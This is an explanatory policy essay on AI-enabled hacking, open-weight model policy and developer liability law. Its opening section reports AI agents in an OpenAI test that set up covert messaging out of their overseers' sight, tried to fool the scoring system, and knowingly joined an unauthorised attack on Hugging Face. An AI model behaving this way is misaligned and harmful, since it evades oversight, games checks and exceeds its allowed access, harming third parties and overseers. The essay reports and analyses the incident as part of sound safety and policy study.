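In early July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working alone on a task, and meant to keep them from reaching one another or the internet.

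The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with one from the safety group Redwood Research. Many agents had impossible tasks. They discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

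Each agent's task was to obtain a secret code by breaking into a program. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in, but they believed the scoring system would check how they had got them. They looked for ways to fool it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face in search of clues. Some recognised that this was outside their task and carried on. The agents used previously unknown flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online to gain control of servers and copy some private data.

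The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test never checked how an agent had got the code. OpenAI also admits that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. It says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant.

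In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it identified any important removals.

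Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.) The staff then used GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face still didn't know who had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role two days later.

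### Why both sides cite the incident

Supporters of open models point out that a closed lab lost control of its system without noticing, and that the victim turned to an open model when closed ones refused to help. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". Nvidia, quoted by Axios, argued that defenders who can't run advanced AI themselves are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

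Sceptics see the incident as showing what a capable model can do when its safeguards are off and nobody is watching closely. Some copies of any open model will run in those conditions permanently. OpenAI was able to deactivate its research model and encrypt the weights once it understood what had happened, but nobody could do that to a published model. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for pacing.

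The incident is strong evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but much weaker evidence that publishing them would be safer. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack after it was detected, but does not say that the model stopped it. Closed models failed because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company can fix that by vetting security teams in advance and giving them access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which is sensible even if closed labs improve their vetting, because attack logs can contain passwords.

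SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks cited the episode and wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. But he wrote this on 19 July, eight days before Moonshot published K3's weights. If K3 was more helpful, it was because Moonshot had set looser safeguards on a model it still controlled.

The attack also complicates the claim that openness avoids single points of failure. Many developers share their models through Hugging Face, so anyone who secretly altered popular files there could reach the users of many developers' models. Hugging Face found no sign that this had happened.

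### Project Glasswing and Open Source Shield

Anthropic and Z.ai have both tried to help defenders, in different ways. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under seven weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company began adding about 150 organisations in June.

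Anthropic widened access again in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have the newer Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions directly. This prevents an attacker who gets an account from simply asking for an attack, but it also prevents a defender from asking for help with an unusual problem. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

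Z.ai announced Open Source Shield together with GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Open Source Shield audits selected open-source projects, offers model access for defensive work and adds code checks to Z.ai's programming tool. People who maintain open-source projects can have a GLM model scan their code, Axios noted. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights two weeks after the announcement, which made the model available to everyone else.

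| | Project Glasswing | Open Source Shield and open release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | About 200 organisations, then business customers and some open-source projects | Selected projects, then anyone who can run or rent GLM-5.3 |
| Head start over attackers | Almost five months | Two weeks |
| Who is left out | Small teams without a contract or a place in the programme | Teams without the money or skill to use the model |
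| Control over misuse | Anthropic can block requests and close accounts | Z.ai has none over downloaded copies |

The five months run from the launch of Glasswing to the release of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues treat as the arrival of comparable open models. GLM-5.3's reach is harder to measure. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in a month, but one person can download a model many times. It also lists 753 billion weights, not 320 billion, so at one byte per weight, storing the weights alone takes about ten 80-gigabyte chips. A volunteer maintainer would have to rent the model from a host or rely on Z.ai.

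### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's results. The security company counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws by 2 November, and Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Anthropic has also started a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to judge its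 claims.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes Glasswing look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) explains that the ledger includes findings it has not yet sent to maintainers, who have therefore had no chance to act on them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software.

Still, Anthropic agrees that the shortage is now in the capacity to verify, disclose and patch flaws, and Z.ai faces the same shortage. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects at launch, but news.baeke.info counted only 53 that Z.ai had disclosed. Open release lets many more people look for flaws but doesn't give the projects more maintainers. Models can draft patches, but somebody who understands the program still has to check them. OpenSSF's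 *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) therefore asks policymakers for sustained investment in shared software, beyond paying for individual fixes.

### Patching time, cost and who moves first

Suppose defenders need r months to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. They get a capable model h months before attackers do, and attackers then need x months to find the flaw and build an attack. The system is exposed for

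$E = r - h - x$

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table uses invented repair times and assumes that attackers need one month.

| Defender | Repair time (months) | Exposure with a five-month head start | Exposure with a two-week head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary business | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Hospital with old equipment | 24 | 18 | 22.5 |

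With or without the head start, the cloud company is safe and the hospital is exposed for most of two years. The head start makes the greatest proportional difference to the business in between. But a business outside Glasswing gets no head start, and a freely available model may be its best way to shorten the repair time.

AI is reducing the time people have to install a security fix before someone exploits the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers traditionally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but in an open-source project the fix itself can reveal the flaw to attackers before everyone has installed it.

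Cheap models help both defenders and attackers, but attackers can use them more selectively. A defender has to search a whole system and pay people to repair it, while a criminal can try a thousand targets and stop at the first success. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, warns that criminals with private models could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. Investigating an attack can also be expensive. METR estimates it used about $400,000 in free AI model credits to study the Hugging Face incident.

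GLM-5.3's results are mildly encouraging for defenders. Z.ai reported that the model slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but was well behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Defenders sometimes build attacks to prove that a flaw is real, but they can fix many flaws without doing so. The defenders' advantage may not last, because GLM-5.3 improved most on its predecessor at building attacks.

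Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. AISI found that open models follow closed ones within four to seven months, and if that continues, attackers will get dangerous models. But securing systems takes time, so someone who accepts Lawfare's advice still has a reason to want attackers to get those models later.

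### Why biology is different

Amodei warned that repairs in biology could take years. If a defence takes three years, a five-month head start shortens the delay by less than a seventh. In Anthropic's July statement, he therefore disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

Vetted access would also exclude fewer legitimate users in biology than in cybersecurity. Everyone with a computer has to protect it, so a vetted programme for cybersecurity leaves out many people who need help. Far fewer people design vaccines or track outbreaks, and many of them work in institutions that governments already supervise. Laboratories in poorer countries could still have trouble qualifying.

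All this assumes that a model can help an attacker overcome the practical obstacles to making a weapon. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear evidence that models from mid-2025 could do so.

### What nobody has measured

The value of finding flaws first depends on whether attackers would have found the same ones. Each repair removes a good part of what attackers can use if a program has only a few serious flaws, but if it has thousands, they can use another. Two teams discovered Heartbleed independently at about the same time, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. The duplicates therefore don't show that other people found the flaws first, although VulnCheck suggests they do.

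VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. The attackers may have had little use for the rest, or the fixes may have arrived in time. Records of when each affected organisation installed a fix would help distinguish these explanations.

There is also no controlled comparison of open and closed models in defence. Researchers could give similar security teams the same simulated break-in, let some use an open model and others a closed model with vetted access, and measure how long each team takes to contain the break-in. Hugging Face's experience shows that the choice of model can matter in an emergency, but a single case doesn't show how often it does.

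Public weights give outsiders only part of what they need to investigate incidents in which models act on their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, but whoever was using it still controls access to the transcripts and staff.

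## Who should answer for harm done with open models

If a criminal uses a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue the criminal. But it may never learn who the criminal was, and few criminals could pay for the damage, so the hospital's lawyers will look for someone else to sue, such as the company that published the model's weights. Nobody knows whether that company would owe anything because, as Mishcon de Reya notes, there is no precedent on whether releasing an open-weight model that later enables a large attack counts as negligence.

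### Regulating use instead of development

a16z thinks the company should owe nothing. It wants lawmakers to pursue whoever is mainly responsible for a harm, and to spare open developers any liability for what other people do with their models. Part of its argument is about how the industry works. One organisation may train an open model, another may own the machines that run it, a third may turn it into a service, and a fourth may build a product on that service and sell it. The company that sells the product chose what it is for, so a16z expects that company to be the responsible one in most cases.

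a16z applies similar reasoning to disclosure. A startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't describe the original training data, so a16z wants disclosure duties to fall on whoever trained the original model. It also warns against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that no open developer could obey. For example, a law might require developers to revoke the licences of abusive users, but open-source licences are irrevocable.

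The principle behind all this is that responsibility follows control, which is also the title of a dri.es blog post by a supporter of open weights (*Responsibility follows control*). The law often works that way. A carmaker isn't liable when robbers escape in one of its cars, and since 2005 a federal statute has shielded American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. But an open developer has complete control of its model until it chooses to give that up by publishing the weights. Similarly, losing control of dynamite doesn't clear a quarry of blame if it left the dynamite in an unlocked shed and thieves took it.

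a16z's rule also works badly when nobody meant any harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it is easy to say who was responsible. If a small business ran an open model that did the same thing, the business would have given it an innocent task and the developer would have had no control over the copy. a16z would place the duty on those who "commercialize and deploy systems and have the power to mitigate harm", but a small business may have no way of foreseeing such an attack.

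Supporters of precaution want evidence of safety before release, at least where the harm may be irreversible. Punishing someone for using a model to start an epidemic, for example, can't bring back the victims. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, with a model's openness depending on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm, so requiring literal proof would stop every release. Most current proposals call for tests instead.

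Liability is a compromise. It leaves developers free to publish a model but makes them pay for harm done with it, which gives them a reason to test the model first.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. It is careless to skip a precaution if

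$B < P \times L$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Following the industry's habits is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, Hand held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. A victim of negligence must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. This is difficult when a criminal acted in between, unless the developer should have foreseen the crime.

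Under product liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, such as a design it could reasonably have made safer or a missing warning. American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. It is also hard to say what is defective about a model that follows a criminal's instructions after the criminal has removed its safeguards.

Strict liability applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution. Courts usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

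To win a negligence case, the hospital would therefore have to show that Z.ai skipped a reasonable precaution. In a product liability case, it would have to show a defect. Under strict liability, it would need to show neither, but it would still have to connect GLM-5.3 to the damage.

### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on tests that would remove a 1% chance of its model causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is

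1% × $500 million = $5 million

so the tests are worth their cost, and by Hand's formula it would be negligent to skip them. But suppose the developer has only $50 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only

1% × $50 million = $0.5 million

The developer saves $1.5 million on average by skipping the tests, while other people bear $4.5 million of the expected harm. Strict liability would not change its decision, because it could not pay more even if it owed more. The tests make financial sense for the developer only if it has at least $200 million to lose.

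The law could solve this by requiring insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 million would charge at least $5 million for an untested model and very little for a tested one, so the developer would save money by testing. But insurers set prices by studying past losses, and there are hardly any yet from AI catastrophes. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Open models are especially hard to insure. An insurer can require the developer of a closed model to monitor its users and fix problems, but once a model's weights are public, the insurer has to rely on tests done before release.

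In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a further remedy, which would combine strict liability and compulsory insurance with extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose the untested model also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million in damage. A court could add $22.5 million to the damages for that accident, because a 20% chance of owing $22.5 million equals the $4.5 million of expected harm that the developer could never have paid for. A developer that had tested the model would not owe the extra sum, so testing would save it $5 million in all.

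Weil's method requires courts to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It also relies on small accidents being more common than large ones. That is plausible for hacking, but in biology the first serious accident might itself be a catastrophe.

### A strict liability bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make a developer strictly liable if its frontier model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for five years for any such harm that was reasonably foreseeable, including harm from models that others derived from its own. a16z opposes this kind of liability for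 downstream misuse.

The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), its summary of the bill, that victims can't prove carelessness because only the labs have the evidence. That is less true of open models, since the victim's experts can download and test the weights. They would still need the developer's records to find out what it knew before release.

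Supporters of open models reply that such rules would end open release by small developers. The bill mostly avoids this. It covers only developers that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure left in brackets for each state to settle. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 for 56 days on 1,024 chips. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ calculations a second for each chip, that comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, a twentieth of the threshold. The bill also exempts universities, hosts and downstream developers.

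Under these exemptions, a small company that removed the refusals from a powerful open model and published the altered version would not be liable under the bill, but the original developer could be liable for all of the harm. Victims could still sue the small company under other laws. The threshold applies to the developer, not the model, so a large lab would also be liable for a small model capable of causing a catastrophe.

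The objection is more convincing for large open developers, because they give away most of the value of their models. Suppose a model brings the public $100 million in benefits and $5 million in expected harm, and earns its developer $3 million. Publishing the model would leave the public much better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $2 million. A closed developer could raise its prices to cover the cost.

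The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines, whose makers earn much less from them than the public gains. Since 1988 a federal fund has compensated people whom vaccines injure, using a small tax on each dose, and the manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits. A levy on companies that host open models could pay for a similar fund, which would compensate a hospital even if nobody caught its attacker. But the fund would weaken developers' reason to test their models, so the government would have to require testing separately.

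Lawsuits and insurance requirements would have little effect on foreign developers such as Z.ai, which might never pay the damages an American court awarded the hospital.

### California's SB 1047

The best-known attempt to make developers answer for catastrophes was SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent critical harms, including mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The table lists the main duties in the final version.

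| Duty | Could an open developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes, because the duty covered only copies under its control |
| Write and publish a safety plan | Yes |
| Test for the ability to cause critical harm | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes for a weak model; for a dangerous one, perhaps only by not publishing it |
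| Take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it | Only in part, since users can alter and rename copies |
| Hire outside auditors and report safety incidents | Yes, though it would hear of few incidents |

a16z objects most to the duties on safeguards and tracing. It quotes Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. His comparison is a good argument against the tracing duty but not against the whole bill, because an open developer could do most of what the bill required before publishing anything. The bill also treated a fine-tuned version as the original developer's responsibility unless somebody had spent at least $10 million and a great deal of computing on the changes. That would have protected small downstream developers, at the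 original developer's expense.

Other critics thought the bill too lenient. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that under an early version a developer would not break the law if it reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model had no dangerous capabilities. LawAI preferred to hold developers liable for harm even if nobody could prove they should have foreseen the specific danger.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California shouldn't wait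 for a catastrophe before acting.

According to a16z, worries about open source helped defeat such proposals. Those worries may have influenced Newsom, but he did not give them as a reason. His complaint about basic uses resembles a16z's view that the law should focus on harmful use, but his point about small models would, if anything, justify a law that covered more developers.

### What California and New York adopted instead

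Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes its fullest duties on those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

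SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown and tracing duties and its ban on releases that carry an unreasonable risk, so an open developer can comply with all of SB 53. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but their lawyers could use a company's published plan as evidence in a negligence case, especially if the company had ignored it. The law's effect depends heavily on how officials apply it. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

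New York's RAISE Act was stronger when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. a16z objects to early versions because they covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. An open developer in Texas cannot know whether someone is running its model in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

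The state's financial regulator will house the office that oversees the act. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

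The next state laws may be tougher. Axios reported that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

### Europe's exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open models from having to give regulators and downstream developers detailed technical documents. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it, under a free and open-source licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it limits the number of users or requires some businesses to get separate permission, which would exclude the licences of Kimi K3 and Llama 3.1.

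The exemption from paperwork also ends when an open model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, even if its weights are public. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

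The EU's new Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, sets out whom victims can sue. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so its maker must pay for harm from a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so in the hospital example an injured patient could sue but the hospital couldn't.

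The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for any defect in the product, including one in the free software. A patient injured by a faulty medical app would therefore sue the company selling the app, not the university that gave away the model inside it.

This comes close to a16z's principle, but it protects only non-commercial developers, rather than all open developers. A company can give something away and still be doing business, so Nvidia or Meta might not qualify when they publish a model that helps sell their other products. The directive also requires a defect, so it may do little for victims of a crime committed with a working model.

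### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal risk if it meets certain conditions. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one that would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers disclosed how they had trained and tested their models. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bargain as "transparency as the price of limited liability". The idea makes sense where a trained professional checks the model's advice before anyone relies on it. It is much harder to justify for hacking, where no such professional checks the model's output before someone uses it against a victim.

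The big labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together on security without the legal risks that Lawfare describes. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposes that any lab claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk tests.

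Both sides would gain something they have asked for. The labs could share information about distillation and dangerous flaws, and developers could plan around a steady supply of American models, which they have lacked because Meta has changed course. A schedule would also suit older models because defenders would have had time to prepare for what those models can do.

The plan leaves two difficult questions open. The first is how dangerous a model must be to fail the tests. A strict standard would let the labs keep their antitrust protection while publishing very little. The second is who pays if a model passes the tests and then helps someone attack a hospital, since the safe harbour covers only antitrust. Congress could add protection from liability for developers whose models pass. For negligence claims, this would mainly add certainty, because a developer that had tested its model well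 would already have a strong defence.

### Review before release

In June 2026 the federal government began to intervene before models are released, although developers' participation is formally voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created a framework under which developers can have federal agencies assess frontier models for national security risks. Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The government may get access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

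Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Claude models off the market, which gave companies reason to wonder how voluntary the framework was. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, raised that question and also asked what counted as a frontier model. In October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and whether companies may also share them with foreign governments.

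An open developer could easily let officials test a model for 30 days. Review before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. But secret rules especially hurt small developers, which can't prepare for a test they haven't seen or afford lawyers to negotiate. Such rules are also hard to reconcile with a16z's request for lasting certainty that builders can publish without fear of a later crackdown.

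Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government should outlaw open models that fail its review. Supporters of open models object that only criminals would then have them, as opponents of gun control say about guns. The article replies that people would still need Hugging Face or a big cloud company to get or run the models, and that American law can reach both. But a state or a well-funded criminal group could run a copy from abroad on its own computers.

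A ban would also have drawbacks outside security. Meyers and two other writers ask in Lawfare what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Scholars at Brookings compare a ban on Chinese models with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which they blame for higher prices. They also expect a ban to provoke retaliation and weaken incentives to innovate.

### The fight over state laws

Technology companies have long wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws and replace them with one federal standard. Their best argument is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms and for open developers who can't control where people use their models. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so pre-emption could remove the state rules without replacing them.

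In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a nearly 300-page draft bill that would change AI liability, Section 230 and state regulation, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026).

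The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan made the most serious attempt at a compromise in June, two days after Trump's order. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support pre-emption, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded her to act. Their draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules on the development of frontier models for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the block would have covered rules on training, testing and release, but states would have kept their general laws on product liability and deceptive practices.

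The draft divided the work much as a16z might, with states policing harmful use and the federal government handling development. Victims could still have sued under ordinary state law. It is less clear how the draft would have affected a law like the Future of Life Institute's bill, which concerns liability but applies only to frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labour groups opposed it too.

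By autumn the proposals put more responsibility on developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than Trahan and Obernolte's bill, by then named the FRONTIER Act, and thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

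### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of the argument spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with money from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules.

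Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, so the results are weak evidence of what they think about liability or open models. But the industry did not get the Congress it wanted, even though it outspent the other side.

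Pre-emption has since lost support. By early December there were three serious frontier bills, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main rule | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
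| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | A licence before release | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for some harm | Stronger ones remain |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules, and Maloy says she wants Utah to have room to set its own safeguards.

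The bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This would cover attacks that nobody ordered, which a16z's rule leaves out, without making developers pay for every crime committed with their models. Liability is harder to assign with open models. If a business fine-tunes one and the altered model breaks into another company's network, a court would have to work out whether the original training or the fine-tuning caused the break-in.

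Most of the bill's provisions would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost at once. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the new one. It would then need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
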